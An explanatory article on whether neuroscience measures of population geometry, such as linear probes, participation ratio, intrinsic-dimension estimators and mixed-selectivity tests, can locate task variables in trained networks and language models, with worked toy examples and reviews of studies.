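# Can Neuroscience Measures of Population Geometry Locate Task Structure in Trained AI Networks?

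## What would it mean to locate a task variable in a network's activity?

Population geometry is the arrangement of a neural population's activity in an abstract space with one axis for each neuron. A neuroscientist who records a hundred cells at once can treat each joint pattern of firing as a point with a hundred coordinates, then measure distances and angles between the points or count the dimensions they fill. The same method works for a trained artificial network, which also produces a list of numbers for every input, and *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) places neurons and artificial units in the same kind of space. AI researchers have borrowed the measures to try to find where a trained network holds the information its task depends on, and in what form.

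### Networks, layers and readouts

An artificial network consists of units that loosely resemble neurons. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) describes each unit as taking a weighted sum of inputs from other units and transforming it nonlinearly into an output, its activation. Engineers usually stack the units in layers, so that the activations of one layer form the input to the next. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs a task. Nobody decides in advance what a particular unit should respond to, so researchers have to find out after training. The list of activations at one layer and one moment is the activation vector. For a layer of 500 units, this vector is a point in a 500-dimensional activation space.

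A recurrent network processes its input one step at a time. At each step it computes a new activation vector, the hidden state, from the current input and the previous hidden state, so any information it retains about earlier inputs must be encoded in that vector. During a trial, the hidden state traces a path through activation space.

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, handles a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintains a separate vector for every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this vector as a residual stream, a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position on its own. If $h_0$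 is the vector that encodes the token at the input, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, who leave out a rescaling step for simplicity. Because layers add to the stream, something that layer 3 writes can still be there at layer 20, unless a layer in between cancels it. A model with 40 layers that reads 100 tokens yields 4,000 of these vectors, and any of them could be the one that matters.

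Much of what follows relies on the linear readout, or linear probe, which assigns a weight to every unit, adds up the weighted activations and compares the sum with a threshold. Geometrically, it divides activation space in two with a flat surface called a hyperplane. A researcher fits the weights on activation vectors with known labels, without changing the network, and then measures the readout's accuracy on vectors not used in the fit. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for the intermediate layers of deep networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where they found that classes became steadily easier to separate from layer to layer. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the linear probe is essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists already used to analyze brain scans.

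Researchers prefer linear readouts partly for convenience and partly because a unit in the next layer also starts by taking a weighted sum, so information that a linear readout can recover is available to the network in a single step. But a linear readout only approximates what a brain or network can do. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that it can underestimate the usable information, because single neurons can perform some nonlinear operations. It can also overestimate it, because biological connections are sparse and there may be no cell that receives the particular sum the readout computes.

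### Four points in activation space

Suppose a network sees one of two stimuli, A or B, together with a cue for one of two rules. Under rule 1, the correct response to A is left and the correct response to B is right. Rule 2 swaps these responses. Stimulus and rule are binary task variables that combine to make four conditions. The correct response is a third variable, which can be determined only from the stimulus and rule together.

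A researcher runs many trials, averages the activation vectors within each condition and obtains four points. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, set such data out as a matrix of units by conditions, whose entries for one condition give a point in activation space and whose entries for one unit give that unit's response profile. With three units and invented numbers, two possible outcomes are these:

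| Condition | Correct response | Flat code | Raised code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, rule 1 | left | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| B, rule 1 | right | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| A, rule 2 | right | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| B, rule 2 | left | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

In the flat code, the points form a square. A linear readout can recover the stimulus from unit 1 and the rule from unit 2, but no linear readout can recover the response. The two "left" conditions are at opposite corners of the square, so no straight line separates them from the two "right" conditions.

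In the raised code, unit 3 is active only for B under rule 2. This single difference lifts one corner out of the plane. The sum $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3$ is now 0 for both "left" conditions and 1 for both "right" ones, so a linear readout can recover the response. But the stimulus no longer has one direction that holds under both rules, because changing it from A to B moves the activity by (1, 0, 0) under rule 1 and by (1, 0, 1) under rule 2.

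Research networks can be nearly this simple. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024), Alleman and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on noisy samples around four random points.

### From single cells to populations

Neurophysiologists long studied one neuron at a time and usually asked what made it fire. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recount how face cells, and the "gnostic" cells that theorists proposed as detectors of whole objects, first served to explain how the brain represents objects. Some researchers always disagreed with this focus on single neurons. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, trace the idea that the population is the real unit of computation to Donald Hebb's cell assemblies in the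 1940s and to Apostolos Georgopoulos's population vectors in the 1980s, which combined the preferred directions of many motor cells to predict a single movement.

Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, give two reasons why the dissenters' view spread. First, electrodes can now record from hundreds or thousands of cells at once. Second, many cells in higher brain areas turned out to respond to mixtures of task variables, and a catalogue of each cell's preferred variable becomes unreadable when most entries are mixtures.

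The four-point example shows the difficulty if unit 1 has activation $s + r$ and unit 2 has activation $s - r$, where $s$ is the stimulus (0 for A, 1 for B) and $r$ is the rule (0 for rule 1, 1 for rule 2). The points still form a square, turned by 45 degrees and somewhat larger. Someone who records only unit 1 gets the value 1 both for B under rule 1 and for A under rule 2, and cannot tell them apart. Someone who records both units can read out stimulus and rule without error, because adding the activations gives $2s$ and subtracting them gives $2r$. Hu and colleagues report that in recordings from the prefrontal cortex, task variables remained decodable from the population even after the experimenters excluded the individually selective neurons.

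Work on artificial networks went through a similar change, but at different times. Barez and colleagues mention that in 1991 Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed sentences word by word. Yet much of the later work on image classifiers started again with single units that seemed to detect particular objects. Hu and colleagues note that a unit's selectivity then proved a poor guide to its importance for the task, although intervening on some interpretable units did change the networks' outputs.

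Three kinds of measure come from the population view. Measures of dimensionality estimate how many independent directions the points vary along, which is two for the flat code and three for the raised one. Measures of selectivity classify individual units by whether they respond to one variable or to a mixture. Tests of factorisation check whether each variable keeps its own direction regardless of the other variables' values. This is true of the square, whether or not it is rotated, but only approximately true of the raised code.

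### Presence, format and use

To say that a network "represents" the rule can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, separate the information an internal state carries from the format it comes in and from its actual use downstream. For the running example the claims would be:

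- Presence: some readout recovers the rule from the hidden state.
- Format: the rule moves the hidden state in the same direction for stimulus A as for stimulus B.
- Use: pushing the hidden state along that direction makes the network respond by the other rule.

Activity can carry information about a variable in a format that a linear readout cannot use. Baker and colleagues use the output of the retina as the classic case. It carries information about which object is in view, since the rest of the visual system has little other input, but a linear readout cannot extract it. The same is true of the correct response in the flat code. All four points are distinct, so a sufficiently elaborate decoder could recover the response even though no linear readout can. A linear readout tests presence and format together, so when it fails, the information may still be present in another format.

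A network can also represent a variable in a simple format without using it, as a toy network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows. The network takes three whole numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, as input. Its three hidden units have activations $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and the output copies the second. A probe on the first unit recovers $i+j$ perfectly, but deleting that unit would leave the output unchanged for every input.

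Trained systems also show, though less clearly, that information can be decodable without being used. Hu and colleagues report that an object's category is decodable across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise. In artificial networks, amnesic probing removes the information a probe has found and then measures the change in behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises the result, which is that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information. The test depends on removing all of the targeted property and nothing else.

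We can also have evidence that neural activity is used without evidence of the format in which it represents something. Physiologists have known for decades that cells in a frog's midbrain respond to small moving dark spots and mediate its strikes at prey. But Baker and colleagues point out that there is still dispute about exactly what those cells represent and in what format.

### What "where" can mean

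Locating a task variable, such as the rule, can mean several things. In a network with stacked layers, it can mean finding the layer that may hold the variable. In a transformer the location may also be a token position, and in a recurrent network it may be a moment in the trial. The location may also be a set of units or a subspace, which is a flat slice of activation space such as a line or a plane. Every unit may contribute a little to a subspace.

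Whether a variable can be decoded, and whether it affects the network's answer, can depend on the layer and token position examined. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, on counting objects. At the final layer, probes accurately decoded the count from the patches that contained objects, but replacing the activations there had no effect on the network's answer. At the middle layers, the same patches influenced the answer, but probes could decode the count from them only weakly. A plausible explanation is that each object patch at first carries local evidence, attention then collects this evidence in a separate summary token, and the final-layer patches hold a copy that no later step uses. A study that probed only the final layer would have located the count in patches that no longer affect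 the answer.

The distinction between a set of units and a subspace corresponds to Ostojic and Fusi's distinction between modularity and geometry. Modularity depends on how the activity lines up with the axes. In the flat code, the stimulus is located in unit 1, but after the 45-degree turn it isn't located in any single unit. The turn doesn't change the geometry. A variable can therefore have a clear location as a direction in activity space without being located in a distinct set of cells. In the secondary somatosensory cortex, an area that processes touch, Bayones and colleagues found different signals in nearly orthogonal subspaces, although the neurons that carried them formed a continuum with no separate groups.

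Finding one location also does not rule out others. Researchers have identified a direction in the residual stream that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also encode refusal in other places or forms.

### What AI researchers have, and what they lack

A brain area contains hundreds of millions of neurons, and an experiment records a few thousand at most. The same stimulus produces a different pattern of activity each time it is shown, so each condition appears as a noisy cloud of patterns. In a network with frozen weights, researchers can record every unit at once under any condition, and in an ordinary deterministic run the same input always produces the same activation vector. Clouds still occur when a condition includes different inputs, such as a hundred sentences that express the same rule. Researchers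 can also intervene exactly, by setting a unit to a chosen value, moving a vector along a chosen direction or changing a single connection. Manipulations of brains are typically less precise, as *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) observes.

Even with this access, explaining a network remains difficult. Lindsay remarks that neuroscientists often blame an unrecorded region or an unmeasured change of state when their data do not fit, and that an explanation of an artificial network can fail even though nothing is hidden. Exact interventions can also mislead. Hu and colleagues cite work in which researchers disabled attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, and later components partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied with the input. The measured effect therefore reflects both the disabled heads' own role and the rest of the network's response.

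A neuroscientist who wants to study stimulus and rule designs a task that presents every combination of the two. AI researchers often have no such task. The combinations matter because variables that occur together can be mistaken for each other. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine a search for the brain's response to the ripeness of apples, using a variety in which the red ones tend to be ripe and the green ones do not. The experimenter will find activity that tracks ripeness, but it may only be a response to colour. Including apples that stay green when ripe would help separate the two. Similarly, in the running example, if rule 2 never appeared, stimulus A would always go with "left", and no analysis of the activity could determine which of the two a direction stood for.

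A language model learns by predicting the next token of ordinary text. No one has listed the variables in that text, many of them occur together, and some combinations hardly ever occur. Researchers can partly recover the control of a laboratory experiment by training small networks on tasks they design, or by writing prompts that cross two variables. Even then, the designer chooses the variables, and the subject may use others. Ebitz and Hayden describe mice that only had to choose between two images. The mice's choices also varied with the location of the image or, in some animals, with shifting combinations of locations, past rewards and past choices, so their behaviour had more dimensions than the task.

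## What does dimensionality measure, and how reliably?

A researcher can count the dimensions of a network's activity from the activation vectors alone, whereas testing whether a variable is decodable or factorised requires labels showing which inputs share a stimulus or a rule. This makes counting dimensions attractive for language models, whose task variables nobody has listed. But "number of dimensions" has several definitions, which can give very different counts for the same activity, and every count depends on which inputs the researcher used and how many.

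### Counting directions of variance

Most measures of dimensionality start from the covariance matrix. A researcher collects the activation vectors for a set of inputs, subtracts each unit's mean, and computes how strongly each pair of units varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix, called principal components, are perpendicular directions in activation space. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of these directions, so a pancake-shaped cloud of points in three dimensions has two large eigenvalues and one small one.

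The number of eigenvalues above zero is the rank, which is too sensitive to be much use: the slightest variation in a new direction raises it by one. The participation ratio weights directions by their variance instead. Let $p_i$ be direction $i$'s share of the total variance. If $D$ directions have equal shares, each share is $1/D$, the squared shares add up to $1/D$, and the reciprocal of that sum is $D$. The participation ratio extends the same reciprocal to unequal shares:

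$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Three equal eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 9/3 = 3. Eigenvalues of 100 and 1 give 10,201/10,001, or about 1.02, because the second direction carries only about 1% of the variance.

A common alternative to the participation ratio is to count the principal components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 95%. This count gives much more weight to a long tail of small eigenvalues. With one eigenvalue of 10 and ninety of 1, the participation ratio is about 53, but reaching 95% of the variance takes 86 components.

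The variance threshold also affects the measured dimensionality. In the four-point example, the raised code's eigenvalues are about 0.40, 0.25 and 0.04. The first two components account for 94.3% of the variance, so a 90% threshold gives two dimensions and a 95% threshold gives three. The participation ratio is 2.12, barely above the flat code's 2. The third component has less than 6% of the variance, but no linear readout can recover the correct response without it, so a component's variance can be a poor guide to its importance for the task.

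### Curved surfaces and nearest neighbours

Suppose a layer encodes a compass heading $\theta$ and its activation vectors lie on a ring, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The variance is equal along both axes, so the participation ratio is 2. But a single number, the angle, fixes a position on the ring. Jazayeri and Ostojic, in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021), distinguish embedding dimensionality, which is two for this ring, from intrinsic dimensionality, which is one. If four units follow $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$, $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$, the participation ratio rises to 4, although the heading is still the only thing that varies.

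TwoNN, a popular estimator of intrinsic dimension, uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points around it evenly fill a $d$-dimensional patch, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius $r_2$. A ball whose radius is $x$ times smaller has $x^{-d}$ of the volume, so

$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d}.$$

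TwoNN estimates the dimensionality $d$ from the ratio $r_2/r_1$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are a point's distances to its first and second nearest neighbours. On a line, this ratio is greater than 2 for half of all points. The proportion is a quarter on a surface and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. For $N$ points, the maximum-likelihood estimate of $d$ is $N$ divided by the sum of $\ln(r_2/r_1)$. On a densely sampled ring, the estimate is 1 because a short arc is almost straight.

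| Activity | Participation ratio | Components for 95% of variance | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud with variances 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cloud with variances 100, 1 | 1.02 | 1 | 2 |
| Raised code (four points) | 2.12 | 3 | not meaningful |
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ring with second harmonic | 4 | 4 | 1 |

TwoNN can overestimate or underestimate intrinsic dimension. In 20 dimensions, the median ratio of the second-nearest to the nearest neighbor distance is only 1.035, so small disturbances matter a lot. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, added noise to synthetic data of known intrinsic dimension and found that TwoNN substantially overestimated it. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that TwoNN underestimates the dimension when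 there is too little data to fill a high-dimensional space, and that the error grows drastically with the true dimension. Noise is mainly a problem for brain recordings, while insufficient data matters more for artificial networks, which have wide layers and can run without noise.

### Why small samples look low-dimensional

After their mean is subtracted, 48 points span at most 47 dimensions, however many dimensions the underlying activity has. The participation ratio becomes less reliable well before it reaches this limit. To see why, we can write it in terms of overlaps (dot products) between activation vectors. If we ignore mean subtraction, it is the square of the average overlap of a vector with itself, divided by the average squared overlap between the vectors for two randomly drawn inputs.

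Scale the vectors so that every self-overlap is 1. If the true participation ratio is $\gamma$, two different inputs have an average squared overlap of $1/\gamma$. But in a sample of $P$ inputs, one in every $P$ pairs matches an input with itself and contributes a full 1. The average rises to about $1/P + 1/\gamma$, which makes the estimate too low. A finite sample of $Q$ units adds a similar term. Chun and colleagues derive the combined result:

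$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

The reciprocal of the naive estimate is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the number of inputs, the number of units and the true dimensionality, so the smallest of these three quantities has the most influence. With 48 inputs, 4,096 units and a true dimensionality of 50, the reciprocals are 0.0208, 0.0002 and 0.0200. They add up to about 0.041, so the naive estimate is about 24, less than half the true value. With a true dimensionality of 500, the estimate would be about 43, so a tenfold difference between two layers would look less than twofold.

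The law assumes that the three quantities are large and that inputs and units all contribute about equally. If a few inputs, or a few units with extreme values, dominate the variance, the effective $P$ or $Q$ shrinks and the estimate drops further.

Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out self-pairs. Write $a_{iu}$ for the activation of unit $u$ on input $i$. The squared overlap of inputs $i$ and $j$ is the sum of the products $a_{iu}\,a_{ju}\,a_{iv}\,a_{jv}$ over all pairs of units $u$ and $v$. The corrected version averages these products only over cases where $i \neq j$ and $u \neq v$. They correct the numerator in the same way, and subtracting the means adds terms with up to four distinct inputs. The numerator and denominator are then each unbiased, but their ratio keeps a small bias because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. For noisy recordings, the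 method takes the factors in each product from two repeats of the same stimuli, so that independent noise cancels on average.

Accuracy can be checked directly only on synthetic data, where the true dimensionality is known. With a true value of 50 and added noise, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, with a slight bias in the smallest samples. The researchers then used recordings of responses to natural images from mouse primary visual cortex, two macaque visual areas and one human visual area. Because the true dimensionality of these recordings is unknown, the researchers tested whether a subset of the data gave the same estimate as the full dataset. The corrected estimate changed least with the number of inputs or recording sites, which shows that it is stable but not that it is accurate.

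The language model test used Llama 3, with 483 sentences in each of nine languages and the activation vector at each sentence's last token. All 4,096 units in the layer are observable, so correcting for the sampling of units made almost no difference, but correcting for the sampling of sentences made a large one. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the naive estimate was far too low at every layer, but it still rose towards the middle layers and fell later. The corrected estimate also showed finer differences between layers. The overall profile survived because, according to the formula, the bias compresses the differences between layers without changing their order, provided that every layer has the same number of units and receives the same inputs, and that a few inputs or units do not dominate some layers more than others. When models are tested on different numbers of prompts, the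 bias can change their order.

### Growth with sample size

Some neuroscientists report how fast the participation ratio grows as a result in its own right. They measure the ratio on larger and larger subsets of a recording and call the slope on logarithmic axes a scaling exponent. An exponent of 0.25, for example, means that doubling the sample multiplies the participation ratio by about 1.19. *Structure is in the zoom* (Amin, 2026) shows that the exponent for one recording of 11,311 neurons in mouse visual cortex depends on how the subsets are enlarged. Adding random stimuli gives 0.25, adding whole directions of stimulus movement one after another gives 0.30, and adding neighbouring neurons gives 0.35.

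Amin splits each exponent into a floor, which is the slope for random subsets of the same sizes, and a shift, which is whatever the chosen order adds. For $n$ independent Gaussian samples from a population with true participation ratio $d$, the expected value is about

$$\frac{d\,(n-1)}{d+n}.$$

This curve is steep while $n$ is small compared with $d$ and flat once $n$ is much larger, so the slope depends on the value of $n$ at which the researcher starts. For $d = 50$ and $n = 48$, the curve gives 24, in agreement with Chun and colleagues' law. The floor accounted for almost all of the exponents for random stimuli and for neighbouring neurons. For movement direction, the floor was only 0.065 and the shift was 0.240. Across 18 recordings, the exponents for random stimuli ranged from 0.11 to 0.75 and followed their floors closely. Most of that variation therefore came from the size of the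 samples relative to the dimensionality of the activity, and is weak evidence of how the recordings differ in their coding.

### Profiles across the layers of language models

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) applied TwoNN layer by layer, mostly to transformers trained on proteins and images. In the largest protein model, the estimated dimension rose to about 32 in the first third of the network, fell to a long plateau between 5 and 7, and rose again at the end. In the largest image model, it also peaked at about 32, then fell to 22 at two fifths of the depth before a second, less pronounced peak.

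They also measured how often an input's nearest neighbours belonged to its own class. This was highest where the dimension was low, right after the first peak. Their results for text were preliminary and less tidy, with three peaks and two minima in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), found that the dimensionality of text representations peaks in the middle layers of several language models. The peak grew during training and was lower for shuffled text, which suggests that it depends on learned linguistic processing. Later studies mostly agree. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026), found a mid-layer peak in every model they tested, and *Geometry of Decision Making in Language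 Models* (2025) reports the same pattern on several task datasets. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak of only 19 to 22 dimensions in six models with layers 768 to 2,048 units wide.

The pattern also appears in counts based on variance, but with more exceptions. In 76% of the 58 models covered by *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026), the middle third of the layers needed a larger share of the available components than the outer thirds did. An untrained copy of one model needed about 91% of the width on average and had no hump, so training produces the hump. However, *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), which measures spread by the entropy of the eigenvalues, reports a different profile for Llama 3.1. The spread is high at the first layer, drops sharply, then climbs to a peak around layer 27, well past the middle.

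Some studies appear to contradict each other because they measure different clouds of points. Most of the studies above use one point per text, but Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, computed an eigenvalue entropy over all the tokens within a single prompt. (The order-2 version of this entropy is the logarithm of the participation ratio, computed without subtracting the mean.) In Pythia, a family of models that predict the next token, the entropy dipped in the middle layers, and the dip was deeper in larger models. Chun and colleagues cite this work to support the mid-layer rise, but a model can bring the tokens of each text closer together while spreading different texts further apart.

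Shuffling also has opposite effects on the two kinds of cloud. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues found that shuffling raised the intrinsic dimension of the tokens within a prompt, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that it lowered the dimension across texts.

The choice of texts can reverse a result. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared texts ending in a noun with texts ending in a preposition. The noun texts had the higher intrinsic dimension at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B, but they contained more than 2,600 different final words, while the preposition texts contained about 43. When each sample had 25 final words and 400 texts per word, the preposition texts had the higher dimension.

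Texts with the same final word form a cluster. An estimator that uses the $k$ nearest neighbours measures variation within one word's cluster if more than $k$ texts share the word, and variation between words if far fewer do. With 10,000 texts and $k = 128$, the changeover begins at about 78 distinct words. The mid-layer peak appeared on both sides of the changeover, which makes it more credible. A second, late peak appeared only at the changeover, and Osman and colleagues consider it an artefact. Baroni and colleagues found late peaks in three model families, which now need the same check.

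Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection. They prove that a Lipschitz map, which can stretch the distance between two points only by a bounded factor, cannot increase intrinsic dimension. Almost every layer of a neural network is such a map, so the rise that nearly every study reports in the early layers cannot be a rise in the true intrinsic dimension. For language models, the true value is zero at every layer, because a finite vocabulary allows only a countable set of inputs.

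The estimates are still meaningful, because the theorem is about vanishingly small distances, while an estimate from 10,000 texts works at the distances between neighbouring texts. A thread wound into a ball is one-dimensional up close and three-dimensional from further away, and a network's activity could likewise have more dimensions at larger distances.

Schulte and Rügamer think the profiles reflect how variance spreads over linear directions. In three language models, they found that the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts through the early layers. If distances of 1.0 and 1.2 both grow by 1, their ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.1, so a nearest-neighbour method estimates a higher dimension. The estimated profile also closely followed the entropy of the eigenvalues. So although the participation ratio and TwoNN differ sharply on a ring, both kinds of measure may largely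 track the spread of variance in language models.

### What a profile can locate

Even a perfectly measured dimensionality profile only allows comparisons between layers. It can't be used to identify the units, subspace or variables involved in the task. For example, the flat code has a participation ratio of 2 whether its two directions carry the stimulus and the rule or two properties of the input that are irrelevant to the task.

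Cheng and colleagues associate the peak in dimensionality with a transition to abstract linguistic processing, while Valeriani and colleagues found abstract information most clearly at the minimum that follows a peak. Both could be right, since a network may need many dimensions to combine information and fewer to hold the result. We cannot tell from the dimensionality profile alone, and in both studies the evidence about what the representations contain came from additional tests.

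A profile can still suggest which layers to examine. Valeriani and colleagues used the low plateau to choose layers for finding distantly related proteins, and did about 6% better than a method that used the last layer. Doimo, Serra and colleagues, in *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024), found that the late layers had lower dimension in models whose activity clustered more closely by the letter of the answer they were about to give. That fits the idea that a model discards other information as it settles on an answer, but the researchers needed the answer labels to find this pattern.

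Amin's shift uses topic labels in the measure itself. In four Pythia models, the participation ratio grew faster at every layer when prompts were added topic by topic than when they were added at random, so each topic contributed directions that the others hardly used. After Amin removed each topic's average activity from the largest model, a linear probe fell to chance, but the shift remained above its chance level at 28 of 33 layers, so the topics differed in how activity varied across their prompts as well as in their averages.

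Amin also tested GPT-2, in which earlier researchers had identified eleven attention heads that help complete sentences such as "Alice gave a computer to" with the name of the other person mentioned. Amin grouped prompts by that name and ranked all 144 heads by their shift. A randomly chosen head from the eleven ranked above a randomly chosen other head 93% of the time, compared with 95% for an ordinary linear classifier. Both rankings require knowing in advance that the name is the variable to look for, and Amin notes that only an intervention can establish which heads the model's output depends on.

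## How do mixed and factorised codes differ, and how are they measured?

Researchers who know which condition each activation vector belongs to can count dimensions and also measure the selectivity of single units and the factorisation of the whole population. Selectivity and factorisation are easy to confuse, but a population can keep its variables separate even when every unit mixes them.

### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

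Take two binary variables, $a$ and $b$, each with the value +1 or −1. In the running example, $a$ could be the stimulus and $b$ the rule. We can write any unit's average activations in the four conditions exactly as

$$x = \beta_0 + \beta_a a + \beta_b b + \beta_{ab}\,ab.$$

The product $ab$ is +1 when the two variables agree and −1 when they differ. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) of $a$ and $b$, and in the running example it corresponds to the correct response.

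*Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) defines three types of unit, which we can express with these coefficients. A unit with pure selectivity responds to one variable, so only $\beta_a$ or only $\beta_b$ is nonzero. A linear mixed unit responds to a weighted sum of the two, so $\beta_a$ and $\beta_b$ are both nonzero and $\beta_{ab}$ is zero. In a nonlinear mixed unit, $\beta_{ab}$ is nonzero, and no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ reproduces the response.

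Unit 3 of the raised code, which was active only for stimulus B under rule 2, is nonlinear mixed because its activation, $(1 + a + b + ab)/4$, includes the product $ab$. Here $a$ is the stimulus and $b$ is the rule, with B and rule 2 coded as +1 and the alternatives as −1. Such units are easy to build. For example, a unit that adds two inputs of 0 or 1, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero is active only when both inputs are 1.

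Measurements are noisy, so an estimate of $\beta_{ab}$ is never exactly zero. The usual test is a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the variation due to the interaction with the variation between repeats of the same condition. The ratio of the first to the second, called $F$, is about 1 on average when there is no true interaction. Researchers label a unit nonlinear mixed if chance would produce an $F$ that high less than 5% of the time. A regression that includes the product $ab$ as a predictor tests for the interaction in much the same way.

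Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, applied the test to neurons recorded while monkeys compared the locations of two stimuli shown three seconds apart. The interaction between a stimulus's location and whether it came first or second was significant in 8.7% of 404 prefrontal neurons and 4.4% of 654 parietal ones. About 5% of neurons would pass by chance, so this is evidence of only a little mixing in the prefrontal cortex and no evidence of it in the parietal cortex.

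*Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports the opposite extreme in a reservoir, a recurrent network with random, fixed internal connections in which only the readout learns. In simulations of 1,000 units, 99.9% had a significant interaction. Training had not changed the connections between those units, so an interaction alone is weak evidence that a network has learned the structure of its task.

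The labels also depend on how the researcher describes the task. Tye and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It is mixed if written praise and spoken praise count as two variables, but pure if praise is a single variable. Likewise, a unit with activation $ab$ is nonlinear mixed for stimulus and rule but pure for the correct response. If we describe the four conditions by stimulus and response instead, the rule becomes their product, and a unit that was pure for the rule becomes nonlinear mixed. This is awkward for a language model because nobody knows which description is right.

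### One code with an adjustable amount of mixing

Suppose that three units have the activations

$$(a,\; b,\; c\,ab),$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the nonlinear mixing. At $c = 0$ the third unit is silent and the four conditions form a square. As $c$ grows, two opposite corners rise and the other two sink, until at $c = 1$ the points form a regular tetrahedron, with all of them equally far apart.

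Across the four conditions, $a$, $b$ and $ab$ are uncorrelated, so the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 1, 1 and $c^2$. The participation ratio is therefore

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(2 + c^2)^2}{2 + c^4},$$

which is 2 at $c = 0$, about 2.45 at $c = 0.5$ and 3 at $c = 1$.

The square has the same shape as the flat code, so no linear readout can recover the XOR from it. If $c$ is above zero, the sign of unit 3 gives the XOR. But the points are then only a distance $c$ from the boundary, so a small $c$ helps only if the noise is smaller than $c$.

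### Counting separable dichotomies

There are three ways to divide four points into two pairs: by $a$, by $b$ and by their XOR. A linear readout can make two of these divisions, or dichotomies, on the square and all three on the tetrahedron. The number of dichotomies that a linear readout can make is therefore another measure of dimensionality. Unlike the participation ratio, it directly reflects what a later unit could compute from the activity. Tye and colleagues note that as the number of conditions grows, the dichotomies that require high dimensionality soon become the majority.

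Rigotti, Barak, Warden and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, applied this count to recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex. On each trial, a monkey saw two of four objects, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. In one version of the task, it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In the other, it used eye movements to pick out the two objects in the right order. The 12 possible sequences and two task versions make 24 conditions.

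There are $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, ways to label 24 points with two labels. A linear readout can produce all of them only if the points span 23 dimensions around their mean. If each neuron's response were a sum of separate responses to the first object, the second object and the version of the task, the points would span at most seven dimensions (three for each object and one for the version). Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of the labellings a linear readout could learn from the noisy recordings, and found a dimensionality close to the maximum. This requires neurons that mix nonlinearly and in different ways, since copies of the same mixed unit would together add only one dimension.

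When the monkeys recalled the sequence incorrectly, the dimensionality fell. A readout could still identify the objects they had seen, so the information was present but its format had changed. This suggests that the monkeys needed the nonlinear mixing to choose the right response.

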